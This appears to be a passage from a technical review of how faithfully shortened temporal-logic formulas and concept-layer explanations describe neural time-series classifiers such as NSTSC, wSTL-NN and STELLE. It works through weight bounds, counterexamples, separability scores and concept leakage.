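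The bound also holds for other values of $\beta$ if the shortened formula keeps the same $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ adds a constant to the mean, and clipping values to the range 0 to 1 cannot increase the difference between the two formulas' values.

The bound applies to one node of NSTSC's decision tree at a time. A small change that pushes one node's output across 0.5 sends the series down another branch, where different formulas apply. A series is certain to keep its class only if the output of every node on its path is further from 0.5 than the weight dropped at that node.

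### A weight of 0.0001 can decide wSTL-NN's output

The "always" neuron in wSTL-NN multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\sigma}$, where $r$ is the margin, so a part that fails badly counts for far more than its printed weight. Suppose that $\sigma = 1$, as in the office experiment, and that a part with weight 0.9999 has a robustness of +1 while a part with weight 0.0001 has a robustness of −10:

$$\frac{0.9999\,e^{-1}(1) + 0.0001\,e^{10}(-10)}{0.9999\,e^{-1} + 0.0001\,e^{10}} \approx \frac{0.37 - 22.03}{0.37 + 2.20} \approx -8.4$$

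The part with the tiny weight has 86 percent of the influence on this output. Dropping it changes the output from −8.4 to +1, which changes the decision. No positive weight is small enough to rule this out, because a large enough failure can always make up for it.

Yan and Julius nevertheless recommend zeroing weights of this size. Their example is a formula that recognises whether a robot has delivered a package, with weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.5 and 0.4984 on time points 0 to 4. They suggest setting the first three to zero to save memory, and say a user could monitor deliveries by checking only points 3 and 4. But if the robot misses the condition by 5 at point 1 and meets it by 1 at every other point, the full neuron outputs about −0.73, a violation, while using only points 3 and 4 gives +1.

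For a series that satisfies the formula, they also derive what fraction of the weight on satisfied points can be removed without changing the sign of the output. This limit depends on the margins in that particular series, so it cannot serve as a safe threshold for all series. It is also too high, because the derivation treats every remaining satisfied point as if it contributed as much as the strongest one. For example, for three points with weights 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 and margins of 1, 5 and −0.1, the limit is 84 percent of the weight on the two satisfied points. But removing only the lightest point, which has 46 percent of that weight, changes the output from +0.17 to −0.07.

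A bound does exist if the margins have a limited range. If the highest and lowest margins differ by at most $W$, then dropped parts with total weight $\varepsilon$ have at most this share of the influence:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,e^{W/\sigma}}{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\,e^{W/\sigma}}$$

The output then moves by at most this share times $W$. This bound is weak for realistic data because of the exponential. In the office formula, light readings from 0 to 800 give margins that differ by about 6. Minute 12 has the smallest weight, about 0.013, but if its light reading is 0 while all the others are 800, it has about 84 percent of the influence.

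A smaller $\sigma$ brings the neuron closer to the true minimum but necessarily makes dropping low-weight parts riskier, because under an exact "always" a single failing point makes the formula false. In NSTSC, a single point can do this only if its weight is large. This makes the shortened formulas safer, but it also makes NSTSC's "always" a poor match for the ordinary word.

### The shortened BeetleFly formula

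Yan and colleagues shortened the BeetleFly formula in two steps but tested only the smaller step. The full formula for the Fly class joins two subformulas with "and", giving them weights of 0.0029 and 0.9971. In that step, they dropped the subformula with the lower weight, classified the test data with the other, and got the same accuracy.

If the two weights enter the calculation like any others, the bound implies that removing the light subformula moves the output by at most 0.0029, which can change the decision only for series that were already almost exactly on the cut-off. But the weights may not enter that way, because each subformula has the form of a whole tree node, and the published algorithm joins nodes by ordinary logic, without weights. If the network used the subformulas as separate nodes, the light one could override the other whatever its weight, and the bound would not apply.

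Yan and colleagues made the larger cut when they put the formula into words. The English version includes only the distance at points 477 to 481 and the derivative at points 228 to 229, leaving out the frequency view and 527 of the 532 positions in the raw view. The parts it keeps have an effective weight of about 0.95, so this cut changes the output by at most about 0.05. That is a good result for NSTSC, because a rule about seven positions gives the same decision as the whole formula on every series whose output is below 0.45 or above 0.55. But this holds only if the rule keeps its weights and truth degrees, which the English version omits. Yan and colleagues do not report how often the rule agrees with the network, either with or without its weights and truth degrees.

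Weights are also a poor measure of how much each remaining part matters, because they don't show how much its truth degree varies. The derivative at point 228 has an effective weight of about 0.29, but its truth degree stays close to the neutral value of 0.5 because neighbouring points on a smooth outline differ by small amounts. Even a change ten times the threshold of 0.0067 has a truth degree of only 0.515. With $\beta = 1$, such a change raises the output by about 0.004. The distance at point 479 has the same effect when it exceeds its own threshold by just 0.03. The sentence presents the two conditions as equal requirements, although removing the derivative condition would probably change few decisions.

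Yan and colleagues also cut the small weights from their GunPoint formula, which left the five conditions joined by "or". They do not report the remaining weights or the shortened formula's accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much difference the cut could have made.

### The shortened wound-healing formulas

The wound-healing formulas have fewer parts, and Yan and colleagues print nearly all of their weights. The data cover 67 mice, each with four protein levels measured on the first day and again on the date of a healing stage. Yan and colleagues extract "MMP.2 is below 12.6113" from the formula for haemostasis, when bleeding stops, and "MMP.2 is above 17.8221" from the formula for proliferation, when new tissue grows. Both statements refer to the later measurement.

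Multiplying the weights along each path shows that the two sentences are not equally good summaries:

| Part of the formula | Effective weight, haemostasis | Effective weight, proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| MMP.2 | 0.936 | 0.512 |
| IL.6 | 0.035 | 0.352 |
| PLGF.2 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| VEGF | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| First-day measurements | 0.014 | 0.085 |

The haemostasis sentence keeps about 94 percent of the weight. The proliferation sentence keeps about 51 percent and omits another protein, IL.6, which has 35 percent.

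The difference affects how far a reader can rely on MMP.2 alone. The paper doesn't report the slopes of its predicates or the learned $\beta$, so the figures here assume that they all equal 1. An MMP.2 level below about 12.47 then guarantees that the haemostasis formula holds, whatever the other measurements are. This is very close to the printed threshold of 12.6113. For proliferation, the same guarantee requires MMP.2 above about 21.6, almost 4 units beyond the printed threshold.

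If a mouse has an MMP.2 level of 17, slightly too low for the proliferation sentence, and every part of the formula other than MMP.2 and IL.6 has a truth degree of 0.5, the outcome depends on IL.6, the protein that the sentence omits. The formula outputs 0.57 and is satisfied when IL.6 is 5, but it outputs 0.40 and is violated when IL.6 is 0.

The condition on IL.6 is that its level is at least 0. In the network, the truth degree of this condition rises from 0.5 towards 1 as IL.6 increases, so higher levels count more towards proliferation. Someone reading the formula as plain logic could easily delete the condition, because a concentration is always at least 0.

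Yan and colleagues support the two sentences with a plot in which most haemostasis mice are below the lower threshold and most proliferation mice are above the upper one. The plot compares the sentences with the mice's true stages. Comparing them with the network's predictions would have shown whether IL.6 changed any prediction.

### The office network with fewer minutes

Yan and Julius tested wSTL-NN with fewer time points on the office data. They limited the number of minutes with non-zero weight and measured accuracy on the 186 test segments. They also tried gate variables, learned on-off switches attached to the weights, which left four minutes. The number of errors follows from the published percentages:

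| Minutes with non-zero weight | Accuracy (%) | Errors out of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.38 | 3 |
| 4 | 98.38 | 3 |
| 4 (gate variables) | 98.92 | 2 |
| 6 | 98.92 | 2 |
| 8, 10, 12 or 14 | 99.46 | 1 |
| All 16 | 99.46 | 1 |

Going from sixteen minutes to two added two errors. Yan and Julius imposed the limit during training, so the network could adjust its remaining weights and its predicate to make up for the missing minutes. The table therefore compares separately trained networks. It shows that two minutes are nearly enough for the task, but not whether the sixteen-minute network depends on the other fourteen.

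The published weights suggest that dropping the low-weight parts makes the formula less faithful to the network. The two heaviest minutes, 10 and 14, have only 23 percent of the total weight, and the heaviest eight have 73 percent. Two minutes are enough for the task because occupancy never changes within a segment, so occupancy for all sixteen minutes can be determined from nearly any one of them.

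The two formulas would disagree on a segment in which someone arrives. If the light is off for minutes 0 to 8 and reads 400 from minute 9 onwards, the full formula gives about −0.87 ("vacant"), while the formula cut to minutes 10 and 14 gives about +2.01 ("occupied"). The test set cannot contain such a segment if the light goes on only when someone arrives.

### Equal accuracy is weak evidence of agreement

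The published tests of shortened formulas compare accuracies. With two classes, two classifiers disagree on an input exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they make $e_1$ and $e_2$ errors, they therefore disagree on between $|e_1 - e_2|$ and $e_1 + e_2$ inputs.

The two-minute office network and the full one disagree on between two and four of the 186 segments. This range is narrow because the networks make so few errors. For BeetleFly, unchanged accuracy after the cut is less informative. If the accuracy was 90 percent, up to four of the 20 test decisions could have changed without affecting it.

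Changes that cancel out in this way are common when people compress language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of storing a model's weights with fewer digits, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but with every method except the mildest, many answers switched between right and wrong, up to 13.6 percent of them. They also tested pruning, which is more like shortening a formula because it removes weights. As they removed more weights, the number of switched answers rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

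Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the small gap that a model's wrong answers tend to have between the best and second-best option. A slight disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often than right ones. In one large model stored with 4-bit weights, 13.2 percent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which made up for the right answers that became wrong.

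Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of changes, which she examined on compressed and perturbed copies of 19 models:

$$\text{share of changed decisions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two leading options, $\Delta g$ is how far compression shifts it, and $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps close to zero. The factor of one half is there because only shifts towards the boundary can change a decision, and about half the shifts in her data went that way.

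The same reasoning applies to NSTSC, with the output's distance from 0.5 as the gap. Suppose that 20 percent of series have outputs within 0.1 of this cut-off, spread evenly, and that dropping a condition shifts outputs by 0.02 on average. About 2 percent of the decisions would then change. This estimate assumes that outputs shift up as often as down, which may be false if the dropped condition is nearly always true. Readers would still learn much more from a list of the network's outputs than from an unchanged accuracy.

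### How many agreements are enough?

Even a direct count of agreements says little if the test set is small. BeetleFly has 20 training series and 20 test series, according to the table of benchmark datasets in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026). Suppose that the shortened formula agreed with the full one on all 20 test series. If the true rate of disagreement is $q$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent series is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

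$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a formula agrees with the network on all 20 series tested, the 95 percent upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 14 percent, so a formula that differs from the network on one series in eight could still pass. With 186 series the limit is 1.6 percent, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent requires agreement on 299 series.

These figures are calculated as if the series were new and independent. For the benchmark results, Yan and colleagues chose the model that did best on the test data, so it may do better on the 20 BeetleFly series than it would on new ones. The office segments come from one room over about two weeks, and neighbouring segments are probably very similar, so the 186 segments contain less information than 186 from different rooms would.

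Unlike accuracy, agreement between the full and shortened formulas can be measured without true labels, so anyone with both formulas can compare them on any number of unlabelled series. The individual disagreements are also worth checking, because a high average can hide the important cases. In regression tasks, *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that simple surrogates could match a neural network closely and still miss the improvements that made the network better than a simple model.

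### Shortened models on new kinds of input

A shortened model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar data but fail to match it on other data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed this in small language models.

One study trained two-layer models on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions away. The study then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the matching opening bracket. One method kept only the few directions in which the layer's internal vectors varied most, which is loosely similar to dropping low-weight parts of a formula.

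With only four directions left, the simplified model matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on new sequences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would conclude that the network generalizes worse than it does.

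A different simplification made the layer attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java functions and tested on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models matched the originals less well on the unfamiliar languages than on Java. The largest differences came when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, reduced agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. But they found no clear difference for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training.

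A feature may account for little of the variation in familiar data and still be essential for unfamiliar data. The same could be true of learned weights in a formula. Training need not give a minute much weight if its neighbours already separate the training series, but that minute could still matter for other series.

Later work found similar failures in larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) kept the 5 percent of a model's internal connections that mattered most for one variant of a task, then tested them on that variant and others. They scored the result from 0, no better than with all connections disabled, to 1, as good as the full model. Each selection also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In one task, the model is given a list of objects in boxes and must name what a certain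 box contains. Connections selected on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The data used to select connections made a large difference to the score on the box task. Connections that Rai and colleagues selected on arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box task, while those selected on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 and 0.70. Anyone shortening a formula could likewise include arrivals, departures and faulty sensors among the series used to decide which parts to drop.

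NSTSC has an advantage over these language models because its bound holds for every series, familiar or not. Removing a subformula with weight 0.0029 inside a node cannot change the output by more than 0.0029 on any input. Unfamiliar data can still produce more outputs close to 0.5, where a small shift changes the decision. The proliferation sentence discards 49 percent of the weight, so the bound guarantees little on any data.

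Such a guarantee is much harder to get for a language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to interpret it. They note that most evaluations of these substitutes use only clean data. They tested one substitute for GPT-2, an early language model, by replacing a single word with a synonym. The substitute's 20 most active features before and after the replacement had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical sets. Some of that difference may reflect a real change in GPT-2, since its own next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of such replacements.

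Ladner and Althoff then used a verification program to calculate the largest possible difference between a substitute and the original over a set of similar sentences. Accounting for this limit while training one substitute reduced the certified difference by about 90 percent. Their program checks one layer at a time, and only for inputs close to each sentence. For a single NSTSC node, adding up the dropped weights gives a limit that covers all inputs.

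## Do formulas taken from a concept layer describe the network or the data?

STELLE's explanations partly describe the network and partly describe the labelled data. The trained network influences which formulas appear in an explanation. The training labels then determine the thresholds in those formulas, whether each formula is negated, and how well the explanation scores.

In NSTSC and wSTL-NN, the trained weights are the formula. STELLE instead starts from a fixed bank of STL formulas and learns how to combine them. Each formula acts as a "concept", a unit of the network with a human-readable meaning, and these units form a concept layer.

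### How STELLE classifies a series

Ferfoglia and colleagues generate the bank automatically. They build templates with at most five symbols, fill in thresholds and time intervals from a grid, and discard formulas that behave almost exactly like ones already chosen. The bank has 500 formulas for each measured channel and at least 1,000 in total. They scale the time intervals to the length of the series.

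The network then computes two numbers for each formula $\varphi$ and series $x$. One comes from a kernel, a function that compares two objects. It averages over randomly generated reference series $\xi$:

$$k(x,\varphi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert \xi_i - x\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}\,\rho(\varphi,\xi_i)$$

Here $\rho$ is the robustness and $\varepsilon$ is a learned scale. The other number is a discriminability score, which measures how unusual the robustness of $x$ is compared with the training series of another class:

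$$G^k(x,\varphi) = \frac{|\rho(\varphi,x) - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from series labelled as a class other than $k$. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.)

*Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, Ferfoglia's doctoral thesis on STELLE, gives an example in which a formula's robustness averages 0.7 in class 0 and −0.6 in class 1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. A series with robustness 0.8 is 1.4 from the class 1 average, so its score for class 0 is 1.4/0.2 = 7. The score uses the absolute value of that distance, so a series with robustness −2.0 also gets 7, even though it badly violates the formula and the first series satisfies it.

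The network can sometimes recover the direction from the scores for the other classes. In this example the scores for class 1 are 1 and 27, so the two series are easy to tell apart, but not from an explanation that reports only a large score for class 0. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that didn't take the absolute value and so kept the sign.

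STELLE standardises the kernel values, divides them by a learned constant, and multiplies them by the discriminability scores. It squeezes the products into the range −1 to 1 and passes them to an ordinary neural network, which outputs the class. The earlier design had a single linear layer here, so each class score was the sum of a separate contribution from each formula. STELLE's network has hidden layers, so the effect of one formula can depend on all the others.

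### From a ranking to a sentence

To find out which formulas mattered, STELLE uses integrated gradients. This method moves the network's input in a straight line from a baseline, here all zeros, to its actual value. Along the way it adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. For a formula with product $z_i$ and class output $F_k$, the attribution is

$$W_{k,i} = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_k(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

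This step does use the network, but the thesis then multiplies each attribution by $z_i$ again, which can change the ranking. Suppose the output is a weighted sum, and one formula has $z = 3$ and weight 1 while another has $z = 1$ and weight 4. Their attributions are 3 and 4, so the second contributes more to the output. After the extra multiplication they are 9 and 4, and the first ranks higher.

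STELLE subtracts the average result for the other classes, takes the absolute value, and keeps the top formulas until they account for 80 percent of the total. That total measures relevance, not the network's output, and STELLE has no bound like the one on NSTSC's dropped weights to limit how far the remaining 20 percent could move the decision.

The next step changes the formulas themselves. For each one, the published algorithm compares the robustness of the explained series with that of every training series labelled as another class, and does the following:

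1. If most of the other series have higher robustness than the explained one, negate the formula.
2. Find the nearest other series with lower robustness.
3. Shift the thresholds so that zero robustness falls halfway between the two.
4. If the formula is still false for the explained series, negate it.

The thesis gives an example that starts with the formula "$x$ is always at least 1.2". The explained series has robustness 0.35, so its lowest value is 1.55. Suppose five series from the other class have robustness 0.42, 0.51, 0.38, 0.47 and 0.28. All six series satisfy the formula, so it doesn't separate the explained series from the other five.

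| Series | Lowest value | "Always at least 1.2" | "At some point below 1.565" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained series | 1.55 | true | true |
| Other class, A | 1.62 | true | false |
| Other class, B | 1.71 | true | false |
| Other class, C | 1.58 | true | false |
| Other class, D | 1.67 | true | false |
| Other class, E | 1.48 | true | true |

Four of the five others have higher robustness, so the algorithm negates the formula, giving "at some point below 1.2". That is false for all six series. The nearest other series is C, with a lowest value of 1.58, so the threshold moves to 1.565, halfway between 1.55 and 1.58. The new formula is true of the explained series and false for four of the other five. (The thesis prints a threshold of 1.165, but the resulting formula would be false for the series it is meant to explain.)

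The share of other-class series that the formula separated rose from 0 to 80 percent, but this measure does not use the network's output. The share would have been the same if the network had ignored the formula or classified the series at random.

The shift is partly defensible. Moving every robustness value by the same amount leaves $\rho - \mu$ unchanged, and negation only reverses its sign, which the absolute value removes. "Always at least 1.2" and "at some point below 1.565" therefore have identical discriminability scores on every series, so rewriting one as the other doesn't contradict the part of the network that uses these scores. For the same reason, that part contains neither the threshold 1.565 nor the direction "below". A more faithful explanation would be "the lowest value of this series is unusual for the other class".

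After the shift, STELLE simplifies the formulas. Some simplifications are exact, such as removing a double negation, but others depend on the data. For example, the thesis describes deleting "pressure stays below 5" when pressure never exceeds 4.2 in any recorded series, even though the condition could matter for a new series. Finally, STELLE joins the formulas with "and".

| Step | Uses the trained network? | Uses class labels directly? |
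|---|---|---|
| Build the bank of formulas | No | No |
| Compute kernel values | Only the learned scale | No |
| Compute discriminability scores | No | Yes |
| Choose the class to explain | Usually, as its prediction | Sometimes, for errors |
| Rank formulas and keep 80 percent | Yes | No |
| Shift thresholds and negate | No | Yes |
| Simplify | No | No |

### A published formula that changed its meaning

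*ECATS* (Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues, 2024), STELLE's predecessor, used a similar shift. Its network separates regular from anomalous series in a dataset of 200 train cruise-control recordings, and its accuracy averaged 96.5 percent over five training runs. ECATS ranks formulas by attention weights, whose value as explanations Jacovi and Goldberg questioned.

For one anomalous series, the original explanation was that the signal stays at or below 37.3 from step 0 to step 24. This was true of every series in the dataset, regular or anomalous. After the shift and a negation, the explanation became that the signal rises above 28.7 at some point during the same steps.

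Ferfoglia and colleagues point out that the original formula did separate the classes, because its robustness differed between regular and anomalous series even though its truth value did not. A network that works with robustness could use this difference. Still, the original formula describes a signal that stays low, while the final one describes a signal that gets high. The choice between the two formulas came from the labelled data.

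### Perfect separability

Ferfoglia and colleagues measure the quality of a local explanation, which explains the decision on a single series, by its separability. This is the percentage of training series from other classes for which the formula's truth value is the opposite of its value on the explained series. They examined explanations on the BasicMotions and Epilepsy datasets, which record human movements, and on ERing, which records hand gestures. Every local explanation had 100% separability.

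This score is weak evidence of faithfulness because it measures how well the formula matches the true labels, not the network's predictions. It is also calculated on the same training series that were used to set the thresholds. It leaves out other series of the explained class, so a formula that is true of only one series scores 100 percent.

The settings also favour a perfect score. STELLE has a parameter for how many series an explanation may fail to separate, which Ferfoglia and colleagues set to zero for these experiments. According to the thesis, this setting requires full separation however long the formula becomes. The researchers also used local separability as one of the goals when tuning some of the network's other settings.

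The threshold shift easily produces high scores. After the shift, a formula separates the explained series from either all the other-class series with higher values or all those with lower values, and the algorithm chooses the larger group. Unless values tie, any formula therefore separates at least half of the other-class series. A formula that orders the series at random separates about three quarters of them on average.

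Joining formulas with "and" removes more series from other classes, because a series has to satisfy every formula to remain. BasicMotions has 40 training series in four classes, so 30 are outside any one class if the classes are equal in size. Four unrelated formulas that order the series at random would leave an average of about 30/4⁴, or 0.12, other-class series. Roughly nine in ten such explanations would have perfect separability. Real formulas overlap in what they measure, so more of them might be needed.

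Sometimes a single formula is enough to separate the explained series from all its opponents. ERing has 30 training series in six classes, so an explained series typically has 25 opponents. A formula that orders these 26 series at random puts the explained one first or last with probability 2/26. In a bank of 2,000 such formulas, about 154 would do this by chance, and the threshold shift would turn each of them into a perfect separator.

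The network's errors are the most telling cases. For each misclassified series, Ferfoglia and colleagues generated one explanation for the predicted class and another for the true class, and separability was perfect for both. The explanation for the true class gives reasons for a decision the network did not make, yet it scores the same as an explanation of the actual decision.

The thesis reports less extreme results on ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats. Average separability was 99.9 percent for correctly classified normal heartbeats, 98.0 percent for correctly classified heart attacks, and 93.2 percent for misclassified heartbeats explained by their true class. Ferfoglia takes the drop as a sign that explanations get worse when predictions are unreliable. The drop may be useful as a warning, but a heartbeat that is unusual for its class is harder both to classify and to separate, so the drop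 could appear even if the explanation had no connection to the network's reasoning.

### Formulas for whole classes

STELLE also produces a global explanation for each class. It collects the local formulas for all training series that truly belong to the class, whatever the network predicted. It then selects a short set of these formulas that separates as many of the series as possible from the other classes, and joins the selected formulas with "or".

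Ferfoglia and colleagues chose the true labels so that the formulas would reflect what characterises the class itself, without "potential model-specific biases" from the network's predictions. This makes sense for learning what distinguishes the gestures in ERing, but an explanation of how the network decides should include those biases.

The class formulas are selective but miss many series. In the table, recall is the percentage of a class's series that satisfy its formula, and specificity is the percentage of other series that violate it.

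| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Recall of class formulas | Specificity of class formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 0.96 | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| ERing | 0.84 | 66.7% | 98.7% |
| Epilepsy | 0.94 | 74.6% | 93.9% |

On BasicMotions, the network classifies 96 percent of series correctly, but only half satisfy the formula for their own class. The network therefore classifies at least 46 percent of the series correctly even though they violate that formula. The minimum is about 17 percent for ERing and 19 percent for Epilepsy. These estimates treat recall as a share of all test series. The thesis gives a later accuracy of 0.99 for BasicMotions with the same recall, which raises the minimum there to about 49 percent.

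The thesis describes recall, specificity and precision as measures of faithfulness to the network. But neither the thesis nor the paper defines them using the network's predictions, and the related separability score explicitly counts true classes. High specificity is also easy to achieve, since a formula that no series satisfies has a specificity of 100 percent.

The gap is clearest for the heart-attack class in ECG200. Its global formula is roughly true when the signal stays above −2.57 until a moment after which it will at some point be at or below 4.68. The formula's separability is 53.1 percent, while the network's accuracy is 80 percent. Ferfoglia concludes that heart attacks distort heartbeats in many different ways, and that the network can recognise them without one common rule. Both conclusions are plausible, and they imply that the network does not use the printed formula to recognise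 a heart attack.

### The case for building explanations in

The main argument for STELLE is that its explanations come from the quantities the network uses. A rule fitted to a trained network may match its answers for unrelated reasons. Ferfoglia describes STELLE's formulas as an "interpretable latent space through which all predictions must pass". Each unit is assigned a formula before training, so its meaning doesn't have to be inferred afterwards. The ranking then comes from the network's response to those units.

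An experiment in the thesis supports this argument. Ferfoglia trained several versions of STELLE on synthetic series with three equally common classes and tested each on 100 series, averaging over three training runs:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full STELLE | 93.33% |
| Robustness values only | 90.00% |
| No discriminability scores | 61.67% |

Accuracy falls by almost 32 percentage points without the discriminability scores. These scores depend on a series only through its robustness on the formulas, so the full network very probably relies on robustness. This drop in accuracy is better evidence than a rule fitted from outside the network could offer, although the comparison is between separately trained networks.

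The argument is strongest for the ranked list of formulas before post-processing. It is weaker for the final sentence, because the network never receives the shifted and negated formulas. It also supports the layer as a whole more than any single formula, because a network with thousands of formulas could rely on robustness while the explanation cites the wrong ones.

### Concept leakage

A unit can also carry information that its label doesn't mention, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a unit labelled "the light is on" outputs 0.9 when the light is on in an occupied office and 0.7 when it is on in an empty one. Later layers can use the difference to detect occupancy. The explanation "occupied because the light is on" would then be wrong, because the light is on in both cases.

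STELLE's kernel values leak in this way if the code follows the published equation. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$k(x,\varphi) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(a_\varphi - 2\sum_t b_\varphi(t)\,x(t) + c_\varphi \sum_t x(t)^2\Big)$$

where $a_\varphi$, $b_\varphi(t)$ and $c_\varphi$ are averages over the reference series and don't depend on $x$. So the kernel value is always a weighted sum of the measurements and their squares. It never computes the maximum in "eventually" or the minimum in "always" for the series being classified, and it can depend on time points outside the formula's interval.

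A series with two time points shows the effect. Suppose the formula is "the first value is at least 0". The reference values are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second value matches the first 90 percent of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the kernel value is $-2(x_0 + 0.8\,x_1)$, so the second value has 80 percent of the first value's weight even though the formula mentions only the first.

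| Series | Is the formula true? | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | −3.6 |
| (−1, −1) | No | +3.6 |
| (1, −2) | Yes | +1.2 |
| (−1, 2) | No | −1.2 |

The last two series have kernel values with the wrong sign. The signs look reversed because the published equation uses a distance, which grows as series become less alike, instead of the similarity used in the earlier design. STELLE's reference series are also smooth, so neighbouring values tend to move together, as they do here.

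In the thesis, Ferfoglia also tested the kernel by using it to predict how unfamiliar formulas would behave on a dataset from their similarity to known formulas. The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Predictions of whether series satisfied the formulas had a negative $R^2$ on all 11 datasets. Predictions of average robustness had an $R^2$ close to 1 on several datasets but −35 on NerveDamage, a set of muscle recordings that STELLE classified perfectly.

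Ferfoglia's explanation is that a classifier only needs the classes to be far apart, while predicting robustness requires the kernel to vary smoothly. Leakage is another possibility, since a network can classify well using information that has little to do with the formulas' meaning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the discriminability scores separately supply the exact robustness.

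Robustness values can leak too. The robustness of "the first value is at least 3" reveals the first value exactly, so the network can use it to test any other threshold. A large bank makes this worse. STELLE's bank for ERing has 2,000 formulas, while each series has only 260 measurements, 65 for each of four channels. The layer can therefore hold more numbers than the original series, and nothing forces the network to discard information that the formulas don't express.

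There are several possible remedies:

- **Replace the kernel values with robustness.** In the synthetic experiment this version was 3.33 percentage points less accurate than full STELLE. Its explanations were also longer before post-processing than those of full STELLE, which averaged 16.3 symbols.
- **Pass on only true or false.** Later layers could then use only what each formula states, probably at some cost in accuracy.
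- **Use fewer formulas.** Many true-or-false answers about the same measurement can still pin down its value. In the thesis, networks with 50 to 100 formulas sometimes matched the accuracy of larger ones, although their results varied more.
- **Add a separate, unlabelled channel.** The network could send other useful information through it, and an explanation could report how much the decision depended on that channel. This makes leakage visible, but the labelled units could still leak.

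### Two missing controls

The simplest control is to compare the formulas with the network's predictions on series that were not used to set the thresholds. For a class formula, this means measuring how often it agrees with the network. For a local explanation, it means finding new series that satisfy the formula and checking how many the network assigns to the explained class.

The series that the network misclassifies matter most here, because only they can show whether a formula follows the network or the true labels. ERing suits this test because it has 270 test series, and the network, at an accuracy of 0.84, misclassifies about 43 of them. In BasicMotions, the network misclassifies only one or two of the 40 test series, so the results could hardly distinguish the two cases.

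The other control is to give the final network random weights and run the whole explanation procedure on it, with the same bank, discriminability scores and threshold shift. If its explanations also had perfect separability, the separability score would not depend on anything the network had learned.

The untrained network is likely to score high. The discriminability scores come from the labels, so formulas that separate the classes have large values before any training. Multiplying by $z_i$ twice moves those formulas up the ranking even when the weights are random, and the threshold shift then improves their separability further.

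Ferfoglia and colleagues report neither control. The thesis does compare ways of ranking formulas while keeping the trained network fixed, but it evaluates the resulting explanations by their length.

Even if an untrained network gave high separability, STELLE's explanations could still be faithful, because the trained network might select different formulas that match its decisions better. One could test this by explaining the same series with both networks and comparing how well each set of formulas predicts the trained network's output on new series. If the formulas from the untrained network did equally well, the trained network's ranking would add nothing to the explanation.

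## How well do rules fitted to a finished network match it?

Rules fitted to a finished network usually match most of its decisions on the inputs researchers check. But the scores reported for these rules are hard to compare, because some cover only the few time series that satisfy a rule and others don't involve the network's decisions. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the rule uses the same measurements as the network.

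These methods are appealing because they work on almost any classifier. Most only require running it on time series and recording its outputs.

### LASTS: rules from synthetic neighbours

LASTS explains the decision on a single series with a rule about subsequences, which are short stretches with a particular shape. Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, present it as a method for any time-series classifier. Spinnato, Guidotti and Monreale describe the procedure in a shorter article:

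1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses series into codes and reconstructs them, encodes the series. The space of possible codes is the "latent space".
2. A search finds the closest code whose reconstruction the classifier puts in a different class.
3. LASTS generates many codes around the classifier's decision boundary and decodes them into synthetic series.
4. The classifier labels the synthetic series.
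5. LASTS records which subsequences each synthetic series contains and fits a decision tree to the classifier's labels.
6. The tree supplies one rule for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision.

In an example from Spinnato and colleagues, a classifier labels a heartbeat from the ECG5000 dataset "normal". Abnormal heartbeats differ mainly in a V-shape near the end. One LASTS rule is based on a subsequence that normal heartbeats contain, and the other on its absence from abnormal ones. LASTS also highlights the important time points, but these don't fully overlap with the rules. Spinnato and colleagues regard the rules and the highlighted points as complementary, but the mismatch also means that neither fully explains the decision.

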